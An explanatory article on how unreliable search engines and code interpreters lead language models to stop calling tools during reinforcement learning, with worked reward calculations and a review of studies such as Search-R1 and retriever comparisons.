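# How unreliable tools teach language models to stop calling them during reinforcement learning

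## How language models are trained to call tools, and what counts as avoiding them

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can draw only on what training has stored in its weights, which is called its parametric memory. To get around this limit with a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, a program outside the model carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before continuing. The two main tools in this research are search engines and code interpreters. Developers can teach a model to call them by having it imitate worked examples, or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

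The score usually depends only on the final answer, not on whether each tool call was worth making. If the tool returns irrelevant documents, crashes or times out, attempts that call it can score worse than attempts that don't, and training may eliminate the calls. It is hard to tell whether this has happened in a particular run, because several other processes also reduce the number of calls.

### One training episode

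In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a search agent that later studies use as a starting point or a baseline. In each episode, the model receives a question and a fixed instruction to reason inside one pair of tags, put a search query inside a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and put its answer inside a third. It may search any number of times, or not at all.

Suppose the model has to find the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It writes some reasoning and then a query, perhaps "director of Jaws". When it writes the closing search tag, the program running the model pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine, and adds the three top-ranked passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the text. The model then continues writing. If a passage mentions Steven Spielberg as the director, the model can search for his date of birth next. The process ends when the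 model writes an answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions. A turn without a well-formed query or answer also counts as an action, and the program then inserts a line prompting the model to rethink.

The whole attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the answer, is called a trajectory, and it receives a single numerical reward at the end. A rule compares the answer with the reference answer by exact match (EM), so "1946" earns 1 and "the 1940s" earns 0. This is called an outcome reward. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for searching, fetching a relevant passage or using the tags correctly.

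### From reward to learning signal

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns probabilities to the next token, and so to the next action, given all the text so far. The raw reward is a poor guide for changing these probabilities, because a reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. The algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a trajectory did than some baseline. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

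Two algorithms dominate the experiments, and they differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect from each point in the text. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second model. It samples a group of *G* trajectories for the same question and compares them with each other. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give the advantage of trajectory *i* as

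$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std the standard deviation. Take five trajectories for the *Jaws* question, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct trajectory has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are correct, or all five wrong, every numerator is zero and the question contributes no reward signal at all. Both algorithms also clip the update, which limits how far one batch can move the probabilities, and both usually add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model.

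Standard GRPO computes one advantage for each trajectory and applies it to every token the model wrote, whether in the reasoning, a query or the answer. Training therefore makes a good query less likely if the final answer is wrong, and a pointless query more likely if the answer is right. These errors may or may not average out over many samples, and training collapse under GRPO has a lot to do with how they add up. In *Search-R1*, the model learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, but the GRPO reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable.

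Retrieved passages sit in the same text as the model's own writing, so a naive implementation would train on them too, pushing the model to reproduce or suppress words it never wrote. Jin and colleagues prevent this by masking the passages, which stay in the context and influence everything that follows but are left out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Masking raised the average EM of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model over seven question-answering datasets from 0.343 to 0.431. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, mask the output of a code interpreter for the same reason, and the practice is now normal.

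Because of masking, a bad tool output receives no training signal of its own and affects training only indirectly. An irrelevant passage changes what the model writes next, which changes the answer. The resulting advantage is then applied to the tokens the model wrote, including the query that fetched the passage.

### Search engines and code interpreters

A search tool's retriever is the component that picks the documents. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with four retrievers over the same Wikipedia text. BM25, the oldest approach, ranks passages by which of the query's words they contain and how often those words occur, so it can miss a passage that makes the point in other words. E5 turns the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning,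 and ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the query's. Exact E5 search compares the query with every passage. Approximate E5 search uses an index called HNSW to examine only some of them, which is faster but sometimes misses the best match.

The fourth retriever returns random passages regardless of the query. It is a useful control because every call succeeds technically but returns no useful information. The retrievers, from best to worst retrieval quality, are exact E5, approximate E5, BM25 and random passages.

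A code interpreter works on much the same loop. In TORL, which uses competition mathematics problems, the program pauses generation when the model finishes a block of code, executes the block, and inserts the result. Li and colleagues first tried a very fast Python executor but dropped it because it wasn't isolated from the training system, so a crash in the model's code (from an illegal memory access, for instance) could bring down the whole training process. They settled on a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains such crashes but adds some delay. When code fails, the model receives the last line of the error message, which Li and colleagues hypothesised would help it write better code on the next attempt. The default set-up allows one execution per response; after that the system ignores further code and the model has to finish in words.

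A program that crashes leaves an error message, but when a retriever returns the wrong documents, the only evidence is usually in their wording, and the model may or may not use it.

### Learned tool avoidance and its lookalikes

Learned tool avoidance is a drop in tool calls that occurs during training because trajectories with calls received lower rewards than trajectories without them. The model must therefore have called the tool at some earlier stage. The clearest example is the random-passage run in the retriever study by Jin and colleagues, where the model soon stopped searching.

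Avoidance in this sense can be the better policy during training, as it is when the search tool returns random passages. It would become harmful if someone later connected a working search engine and the model still didn't use it.

Sensibly choosing not to call a tool can look similar to avoiding it. Many models can give Steven Spielberg's birth year from parametric memory, and a search adds only time and a chance of distraction. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat needless calls as a fault in their own right, which they call tool abuse. Their method adds tool-free trajectories to each group and penalises redundant calls mainly on the easier questions. In three comparisons with GRPO, average calls fell by 18 to 25 percent while performance rose by 7 to 10 percent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) covers several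 such methods. One of them, IKEA, rewards correct answers that needed fewer retrievals and trains on a balanced mix of questions the model can answer from memory and questions it can't.

*SAAS* (2026) points out that a question that at first requires outside evidence may become answerable from memory as the model improves, so a list of "search questions" based on the untrained model goes out of date. *SAAS* therefore samples the current model with search on and with search off, and compares the two groups of samples.

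Some models rarely call tools because they never learned how. Jin and colleagues gave the same search training to a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialised for reasoning. The reasoning model struggled to produce search calls early in training, which they attributed to weak instruction-following. A query outside the proper tags never reaches the search engine, so there is no successful search for the reward to reinforce. Under PPO, the reasoning model learned to search slowly and ended at an average EM of 0.344, against 0.434 for the general model. Under GRPO, its training collapsed and it ended at 0.100. We can't judge the search engine's quality from a low call count at the end of such a run, because the model hardly ever used it.

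Format collapse is the loss of the ability to write valid calls or answers. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, watched it happen in a small Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) on a benchmark of multi-turn function calls. They sorted the outputs into four states:

- healthy tool calls, which follow the required format;
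- healthy responses in ordinary language;
- polluted text, where stray or incomplete tool tags turn up in the middle of a response;
- collapsed output, in which the model opens a tool call and ends its turn at once, with nothing in between.

Early in training, all the output was in the first two states. Polluted text then became more common, and collapsed output eventually took over. Hao and colleagues attribute this to training that made a few control tokens far too probable. The model stayed relatively stable when they tested it with a different tool-call format, so they conclude that the underlying ability had survived. The number of successful calls would drop steeply here, for reasons unrelated to whether calls were worth making.

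### Measurements that separate the cases

Plotting calls per question over the whole of training shows whether calls fell and how suddenly. In a healthy run the curve often rises. In TORL, the share of responses containing code rose from 40 to 80 percent in the first 100 steps, and in *Search-R1* the number of valid searches grew during training. The share of valid calls is how many of the attempted calls follow the format. The share of successful executions is how many of those valid calls the tool completes without an error. This second measure is not very informative for search, since a random retriever completes every call.

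The last measurement is accuracy with and without access to the tool. The table shows what to expect in pure cases, based on the definitions, but real runs can combine these cases.

| | Calls per question | Valid calls | Successful executions | Accuracy with and without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned avoidance | Fall from an earlier level | High while calls last | Low if the tool crashes, high if it returns junk | Nearly equal, even on questions where a working tool would help |
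| Sensible abstention | Fall mostly on questions that memory can answer | High | High | The tool still helps on the questions that need it |
| Never learned | Low from the start | Low, or too few to judge | Too few to judge | Nearly equal |
| Format collapse | Valid calls fall, often abruptly | Fall | Few calls reach the tool | Low wherever the broken format applies |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, worked out the most careful version of the accuracy test. They take a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and run it twice on the same questions, once with the tool on offer and once without. The difference between the two accuracies is the tool-induced gap. They then split the gap into gains, where the model fails without the tool and succeeds with it, and harms, where it goes the other way. Each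 part is a product of three factors. For gains that come from calling:

$$\text{call gain} = P(\text{fails without tool}) \times P(\text{calls} \mid \text{fails without tool}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{calls, fails without tool})$$

If a model fails on 40 percent of questions without the tool, calls it on half of those, and answers correctly after half of those calls, the call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. Ma and colleagues apply this to a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, and find that most of the improvement in training came from the model getting better without the tool. The three factors are just as useful for studying a faulty tool. If the tool starts returning junk, the third factor falls, because fewer calls end in a correct answer. Avoidance lowers the second factor, which is how often the model calls the tool on questions it would fail without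 it. If the model learns to answer more questions without the tool, the first factor falls, and the total number of calls drops even if the model still calls the tool just as often on the questions where it needs help.

The final call count doesn't distinguish between these cases. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a visual agent on questions about the spatial layout of photographs, again with a crop-and-zoom tool. During training, the share of trajectories with a call fell from about 20 percent to about 2 percent. Accuracy rose to 59.2 percent over the same period, although the call count alone would suggest a clear case of avoidance. Extra reward for calling kept the calls up but improved accuracy only marginally. A model trained without the tool reached 58.1 percent, so the early calls may have helped a little. Kim and colleagues suspect, but don't claim to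 have shown, that optimisation favours the shorter, tool-free route.

A steady count of tool calls can also be misleading. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a mathematics run in which the rate of tool use stayed roughly level, but a shrinking share of the calls executed successfully and accuracy fell below that of a reference model without tools. The reward may also raise the count directly. In the multi-agent search system that Sun, Zhao and colleagues describe in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), the coordinating role earns up to a tenth of its reward for search activity, regardless of what the searches find.

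The definition requires that the model avoid the tool because the tool is unreliable, and even the full set of measurements can't prove that. The call rate on hard questions could also fall because of an unstable algorithm or a hidden preference for short trajectories. Identifying the cause requires a second training run that differs only in the quality of the tool, so experiments that swap one retriever for another are stronger evidence than any single curve.

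## When an unreliable tool makes calling it the worse choice

Training can remove tool calls even when the reward has no term for them. If trajectories with a call end in a correct answer less often than trajectories without one, calling becomes less likely. How unreliable a tool has to be before this happens depends on how a failed call affects the rest of the trajectory. The small model below illustrates this with invented numbers, and none of the experiments uses it.

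### The break-even point

Suppose the policy either makes one call or answers directly. Let *q* be the chance that a call returns something useful, *a* the accuracy after a useful result, *b* the accuracy after a useless one, and *p*₀ the accuracy without calling. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so accuracy and expected reward are the same number. Calling earns *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and answering directly earns *p*₀. If useful results really are better than useless ones (*a* > *b*), calling pays only when

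$$q > \frac{p_0 - b}{a - b}$$

Take *a* = 0.6 and *p*₀ = 0.3. The threshold then depends on *b* alone.

| Effect of a useless result | *b* | *q* must exceed | Accuracy with a call if *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misleads the model | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| It is empty, and the model answers as if it hadn't called | 0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| It ends the episode | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The last column describes a tool that fails 60 percent of the time. Answering directly earns 0.30, so calling this tool is worthwhile in the first two rows and a mistake in the third. We therefore can't predict from the failure rate alone whether a model will learn to avoid a tool.

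In the second row, even a tool that works once in a hundred calls is worth trying, because failed calls carry no penalty. Real calls usually use up turns and fill the context. If the training program marks a trajectory wrong for exceeding its turn limit, a long series of calls can end like the third row. Kim and colleagues point out that this would bias a policy against its tool, so they leave such trajectories out of the advantage calculation. Calls in their zoom-tool run still fell to about 2 percent, so that bias can't explain the drop.

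The threshold also differs between questions and moves during training. If the model can already answer a question 70 percent of the time, no tool with *a* = 0.6 is good enough. If training raises *p*₀ from 0.3 to 0.45 and the tool still misleads when it fails, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.63, so a tool that was worth calling can stop being worth it even though the tool hasn't changed. This is a realistic worry, because in the crop-and-zoom experiments, Ma and colleagues attribute 70 to 78 percent of the cumulative change in accuracy to improvement without the tool.

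*b* can also move closer to *p*₀ as the model gets better at disregarding misleading results, which lowers the threshold towards zero. Training with a misleading tool can therefore make the model either more sceptical of the results or less likely to call the tool.

The model's biggest simplification is that it includes only one call. If there is time to retry after a failure, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* calls returns something useful is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.3, three calls raise that chance to about 0.66, so a weak tool can make it worthwhile to call more often.

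### One update on eight trajectories

GRPO turns this difference in accuracy into a change in behaviour without ever comparing calling with not calling. Suppose it samples eight trajectories for one question. Four call the tool, and one of them is correct. Four answer directly, and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The averages are then

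$$\text{with a call: } \frac{1.29 - 3 \times 0.77}{4} \approx -0.26 \qquad \text{without: } \frac{2 \times 1.29 - 2 \times 0.77}{4} \approx +0.26$$

The update makes the one successful call more likely, because its tokens have a positive advantage. But three other trajectories make calling less likely, and their combined effect is larger, so the model becomes less likely overall to call the tool on this question and probably on similar ones.

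A group this small can easily favour the worse choice. Take the misleading tool from the table with *q* = 0.4, where calling is the better choice by 0.36 to 0.30. In groups split evenly between calls and direct answers, the direct answers still do better about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent for the calls, and the rest are ties. The balance favours the tool over hundreds of groups, but it may not over the first few dozen, and a run of bad luck lowers the call rate for the groups that follow.

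Severe faults can also weaken the reward signal. When every trajectory in a group fails, that group has no effect on the call rate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a high rate of injected tool failures left the model with too little reward signal in this way.

### Why avoidance can outlast the fault

Suppose someone repairs the tool after the model has mostly stopped calling it. Calling is now the better choice, but the model benefits only on the rare occasions when it calls.

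The slowdown is easy to calculate for a policy with just two options, calling with probability *c* and answering directly otherwise. Under a plain policy gradient (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation), the expected push on the log-odds of calling is proportional to

$$c\,(1-c)\,(R_{\text{call}} - R_{\text{direct}})$$

where each *R* is the expected reward of that option. At *c* = 0.5 the factor *c*(1 − *c*) is 0.25, and at *c* = 0.02 it is about 0.02. The same reward difference therefore moves the policy about 13 times more slowly when it calls 2 percent of the time than when it calls half the time. At 2 percent, about 85 percent of groups of eight contain no call at all, so they hold no evidence about the repair.

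The organisation theorists Denrell and March described a similar problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, because someone who has been burned once may avoid cold stoves too. They argued that any process that repeats successful actions is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The learner keeps trying options it overrates, which corrects the error, but it avoids options it underrates, so those errors remain.

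*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even when a bad first impression only reduces the number of later samples, rather than ending them. In one example, an option's average reward is zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 because ten new observations dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative estimate. The bias is larger when rewards are noisier, and it fades as samples accumulate.

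Denrell's theorem doesn't transfer directly because a policy stores a probability of calling the tool rather than an estimate of what a call is worth. But in both cases the learner gets little evidence about the option it chooses less often, and the remedies have the same drawback. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning protects against rejecting a good option too early, but also makes the learner persist longer with poor ones. A developer who keeps a model calling a tool in case it improves has to accept failed calls while the tool is still broken.

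In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare an action can become before reinforcement learning with GRPO stops finding it. In their puzzle games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another object, such as a hammer, will work. They trained small models from scratch on recorded games, which let them control how often the models had seen a player switch to the hammer after two failures with the key. When the recordings showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, nine in ten runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts learned to make it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training reduced the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

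The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. With about 10 such groups over a run, the chance of learning the switch was one in ten. It rose to even odds with about 35 groups and nine in ten with about 80. The number of attempts mattered much less, because a second winning attempt in the same group adds little. With four to eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

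This count suggests that an avoided tool's recovery depends heavily on how far its call rate has fallen. Suppose the tool now works and 60 percent of calls lead to a correct answer. With groups of eight and a call rate of 2 percent, it would take about 380 groups to get 35 that contain a successful call, which is a modest amount of training. At a call rate of 0.02 percent, it would take about 36,000. These figures are rough at best, because the threshold of 35 comes from one puzzle world and one training recipe, with models of at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues didn't test PPO. The switch was also rare because of the recorded games, whereas calls to an avoided tool are rare because earlier training made them less likely.

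No published study seems to have trained a model with a broken tool until the calls disappeared, repaired the tool, and continued training to see whether they came back. Jin and colleagues connected trained agents to different search engines, including Google, but those agents had trained with BM25 or E5 and had never stopped searching. They also received no further training after the switch. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changes which group of tools is reliable partway through a session and examines whether agents adapt or persist with the old group. Because it studies behavior within a session, it doesn't show whether further training would restore calls that a model had stopped making.

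Some evidence suggests that early training has a lasting effect on how often a model calls tools. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model rewarded only for accuracy with one first trained in a stage that rewards tool use. The accuracy-only model stayed near one call per sample, while the other made three to five calls per sample in its second stage, even though that stage had no explicit bonus for calling. A habit of calling evidently can persist after the reward that created it is removed. A habit of not calling may be just as persistent, but this comparison didn't test that.

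### Models that rarely call a working tool

A model can get stuck in the same way even when the tool works properly. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a "learning trap" in which models that reason well in text but are new to visual operations, such as zooming, fail to improve at these operations because they start out bad at them. Its remedy is to give the model a bonus for attempting the operations, but only while the model uses them in too few of its responses to a question.

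In the break-even formula, *q* depends on the model as well as the tool. It is the chance that the model writes a valid and sensible call multiplied by the chance that such a call returns something useful. If a model writes a valid query one time in five and a valid query succeeds 90 percent of the time, *q* is 0.18, which is below the 0.25 threshold in the first row of the table. This comparison assumes that an invalid query lowers accuracy as much as a misleading result does.

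Jin and colleagues' comparison of base models fits this description. Both models trained for up to 600 steps with exact E5, the best of the study's four training retrievers. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rarely searched early on, so training had little success to reinforce. It learned slowly with PPO and collapsed with GRPO, ending at an average EM of 0.100, compared with 0.420 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

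Weak instruction following is a plausible explanation, and so is Jin and colleagues' suggestion that PPO did better because its updates vary less. The experiment didn't isolate either one. The two models differ in more than instruction following, and each GRPO group held only five trajectories, so a rare successful search was unlikely to appear in any given group.

The training also included a small reward for following the response format, but the format check accepts a response that reasons and then answers without searching. A model that gets its search tags wrong could therefore collect the whole format reward by making no calls, without learning to write the tags correctly.

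The GRPO score is low even for a model that never searches. Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 0.241 after training with random passages, when it had stopped searching and relied on memory. The two models remember different facts, but the gap suggests that the collapsed run did worse for reasons beyond no longer searching. The problem was less severe in larger models. In a rerun with 14-billion-parameter models, the reasoning model learned to search under both algorithms, ending at 0.432 with PPO and 0.321 with GRPO, compared with 0.459 and 0.491 for the general model.

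### Missed calls in the crop-and-zoom study

Ma and colleagues studied a working tool with two models that can call it, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Only Qwen3-VL had practised cropping and zooming before the experiment. The researchers trained both models using GRPO with groups of eight responses and rewarded only correct answers.

They divide gains and harms by whether the model called the tool, because a tool can change an answer without being called. Its description takes up space in the prompt and can distract the model. Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4 percent with no tool in the prompt and 42.6 percent when the prompt described the tool but the program refused to run it. Qwen3-VL dropped from 53.0 to 40.0 percent. The refusal itself may also confuse the model, so the description may not account for all of the loss.

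The harm from calling has the same three-part structure as the call gain:

$$\text{call harm} = P(\text{succeeds without tool}) \times P(\text{calls} \mid \text{succeeds without tool}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{calls, succeeds without tool})$$

Training mainly reduced the harm the tool caused. Qwen2.5-VL became less sensitive to the tool's description, and Qwen3-VL made fewer calls that spoiled an answer it would otherwise have got right. The gains from calling the tool levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL after an early rise and declined steadily in Qwen3-VL, partly because the questions a model still fails without the tool get harder as it improves. Calls became much more successful on the questions each model had failed at the outset, but hardly improved on those that stayed unsolved without the tool.

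Ma and colleagues then examined 370 questions from three of the benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed with the tool available. The model made no call on 271 of them. The researchers inspected a random 100 of these and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call, 52 had the wrong crop, 37 had the right crop but a wrong answer, and 10 had detail that was still too hard to make out.

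If the sample is representative, about 220 of the 370 failures were missed chances to use a working tool. That proportion isn't the rate at which the model doesn't call the tool on hard questions, because the 370 exclude every question that a call solved. The count also doesn't show how many of the missed calls resulted from training, because it covers only the final model and there is no matching count from the start of training.

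In another training run, Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for responses that called the tool and were correct. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it would have failed and on questions it could already answer, so gains and harms both increased. They also trained the model without the tool and made it available only in testing. The call rate dropped sharply although no call had ever lowered the model's reward, so practice at answering directly was enough to reduce calling. A model that has begun to avoid a faulty tool gets more and more of that practice, which could reduce its call rate further even if its few remaining calls succeed.

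## Training with random, empty and weak search results

A search engine can fail without reporting an error. It may return passages unrelated to the query, return nothing, or find the right passage only some of the time. Researchers have trained models under all three conditions. Models trained with random passages stopped searching, while models trained with weak results searched more, as did some trained with empty results.

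### Four search engines and one training recipe

The best evidence comes from the retriever study by Jin and colleagues, who repeated one PPO training run with random passages, BM25, approximate E5 and exact E5, keeping everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus, and each search returned three passages of about 200 tokens. The training questions came from Natural Questions, which mostly need one fact, and HotpotQA, which needs facts from more than one article. Training ran for up to 600 steps, but if the reward collapsed earlier, they kept the last checkpoint before the collapse.

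The table shows how each model performed with the search engine it trained with. Recall is the fraction of the relevant material that the engine finds. The averages cover seven datasets, two of which the table also shows separately.

| Search engine | Average recall | Average EM | Natural Questions (recall, EM) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (recall, EM) | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | 0.000, 0.237 | 0.000, 0.269 | Soon stop |
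| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | 0.216, 0.341 | 0.216, 0.370 | Rise gradually |
| Approximate E5 | 0.261 | 0.379 | 0.436, 0.468 | 0.146, 0.287 | Stay moderate |
| Exact E5 | 0.304 | 0.430 | 0.462, 0.481 | 0.198, 0.382 | Stay moderate |

The random-passage run counts as learned tool avoidance because the model stopped searching and the run differed from the others only in its search engine. Format collapse can't explain the result, because the model still answered 24 percent of questions correctly from memory.

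The model trained with random passages did slightly worse than one trained with no search tool. In *Search-R1*, Jin and colleagues trained this second model from the same base model and on the same questions. It reached an average EM of 0.276 and beat the random-passage model on all seven datasets. The gap may come from early training steps spent on useless searches, from the different prompt, or partly from chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

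BM25 is the weakest of the three working engines on average, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each question combines facts from several articles, it has higher recall than even exact E5. On Natural Questions, its recall is less than half that of exact E5. The call curve covers training on both types of question together, so we can't tell whether the extra searches went to the questions where BM25 performs badly.

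Jin and colleagues publish two example questions that show how the extra searches arise. One asks which Hells Angel stabbed an attendant at a 1969 rock concert. The model trained with random passages doesn't search, places the event at Woodstock and answers "Manson". The E5 model searches once, retrieves an article on the death of Meredith Hunter and correctly answers Alan Passaro. The BM25 model's first search identifies the concert as Altamont. It then searches twice for the attacker, gets the same irrelevant passage about the Rolling Stones both times, and gives a wrong name.

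The other question asks which American animator's style the French film *Delicatessen* resembles. The BM25 model searches three times, gets an article about delicatessen shops among its results, and ends with "Fail to answer". The E5 model reaches the reference answer, Terry Gilliam, after two searches. In both examples, BM25 returned enough information to make another search look reasonable but not enough to answer the question.

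Jin and colleagues describe the E5 models as searching judiciously, which seems fair for the total number of searches but not for individual decisions. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-evaluates the released seven-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model, which also trained with E5, and finds that it searches on every question, even when it could have answered from memory. Training with a search engine that usually helps can therefore produce the opposite habit to training with a random one, and neither model decides question by question whether a search is worthwhile.

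### Random results compared with empty results

Random passages and empty search results are equally useless to the model, but random passages also expose it to misleading text. One researcher retrained models with the *Search-R1* recipe under both conditions and described the results in a May 2026 blog post. The models could search for up to three turns before answering.

All three runs with random passages used a base model with three billion parameters. The model searched about 1.1 times per question at the start of training and stopped searching within about 150 steps.

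The runs with empty results went several ways:

- The base model, trained with PPO on Natural Questions, rose from about 1.1 to 3.2 searches per question.
- An instruction-tuned model with the same algorithm and questions climbed for about 250 steps, peaked at 4.5 searches and then collapsed to zero. (It could exceed three because one turn may contain several queries.)
- The same instruction-tuned model under GRPO stayed at about one search until it too collapsed.
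- Base models trained on HotpotQA stayed at about one search, as they did with a working engine.

The researcher concludes that a model learns to avoid a tool that lowers its reward, but not one that is merely useless. Nothing in training discourages a wasted search, because the reward doesn't penalize it. This conclusion matches the break-even calculation for empty results.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. It comes from a blog post, and the researcher didn't try random passages on instruction-tuned or larger models. Many runs also collapsed for other reasons. Even with a working search engine, scores and search counts typically peaked within the first 50 to 200 steps and later crashed, with some models producing rows of exclamation marks or mixed languages. Search counts in the random-passage runs fell to zero in the same window, so the counts alone can't rule out collapse.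 Avoidance is the more likely explanation because Jin and colleagues' larger model stopped searching but kept answering.

PPO may have contributed as much to the peak of 4.5 searches as the empty results did, because it also raised the count to nearly four in two instruction-tuned runs with a working search engine. The base model made only about 1.25 searches at the checkpoint with its best test score, so most of the rise in its searches probably came after its answers had stopped improving.

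### Why weak results can raise the count and noise can end it

A poor search engine leads the model to search more, but a worse one leads it to stop searching. Both results make sense given what one more search is worth to the model, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly without useful results and 60 percent with them. It may search up to four times and stops as soon as a search returns useful results. Each useless result distracts it and lowers its accuracy by 2 percentage points.

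| Search engine | Chance that a search succeeds | Cost of a useless result | Best policy | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.02 | Search until one succeeds | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.02 | Search until one succeeds | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0 | 0.02 | Never search | 0 | 0.30 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | Any number is equally good | Undetermined | 0.30 |

With the good engine, the model rarely needs a second search. With the weak one, the first search often fails, but the next still has a 30 percent chance of doubling the model's accuracy, which outweighs the small risk of distraction. With random passages, every search has some downside and no chance of helping.

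As the engine gets worse, the best number of searches therefore rises and then drops suddenly to zero. In this example, searching is worthwhile when the chance of success is above roughly 6 percent. At 7 percent the best policy makes about 3.6 searches per question, and at 5 percent it makes none. A developer watching only the search count could see it rise as the engine deteriorates and have no warning of the drop.

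If the search engine always returns nothing, the reward is the same however many times the model searches. Training then doesn't consistently push the model to search more or less, and the number of searches may drift with random variation or side effects of the algorithm. For example, an extra search might give the model another round of reasoning before it has to answer. If that helps even slightly, searching could still raise the reward. Nobody seems to have tested this.

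The example assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but real retries are probably less likely to succeed. The two Altamont searches retrieved the same passage because their queries shared most of their words. The example also assumes that a useless result always does the same amount of harm, but a model that learned to ignore irrelevant passages would lose little by searching. In Jin and colleagues' run, the model evidently learned to stop searching before it learned to ignore such passages.

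A model can also adapt to a weak search engine by changing its queries instead of adding more. *When should I search more* (2026) covers models trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite complicated queries for a particular retriever. Those trained with BM25 tend to write a single query that lists all the relevant keywords. BM25 matches words, so one long list can replace several narrower queries. This task uses the same retriever but differs from answering questions over several turns.

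Search quality can improve beyond exact E5. *Agentic-R* (2026) trains a retriever for search agents, using queries that the agents wrote. An agent trained with this retriever improved more than one trained with E5. This extends Jin and colleagues' finding that better search leads to better final accuracy.

### Search counts in models that are no longer training

Models can also respond to poor search results while answering a single question, without any change to their weights. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model was run with different search engines, using a tool that returned the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents.

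The comparison between BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large retriever that compares vectors, covers the most models. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9 percent with BM25 to 70.1 percent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, while its searches per question fell from 23.2 to 21.7. All seven proprietary models searched less with the stronger retriever, by 0.8 to 2.0 searches per question.

The effect is in the same direction as in Jin and colleagues' training runs, but it is small for such a large difference in retriever quality. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2 percent of the evidence documents, compared with 14.5 percent for the stronger retriever. Some models didn't search more with BM25. Qwen3-32B averaged about 0.9 searches with either retriever, and gpt-oss-120b, set to low reasoning effort, searched slightly more with the stronger one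 (2.21 times against 2.06).

One model in the comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with *Search-R1*, made 1.78 searches per question with BM25 and 1.69 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, although its accuracy rose from 3.9 to 10.4 percent. Its search count seems to depend largely on its training and hardly at all on the quality of the results. If the same is true of Jin and colleagues' BM25 model, it also learned to make its extra searches over many updates, and it might keep making them with a better engine. This is a guess, because they don't report search counts for their models after a change of engine.

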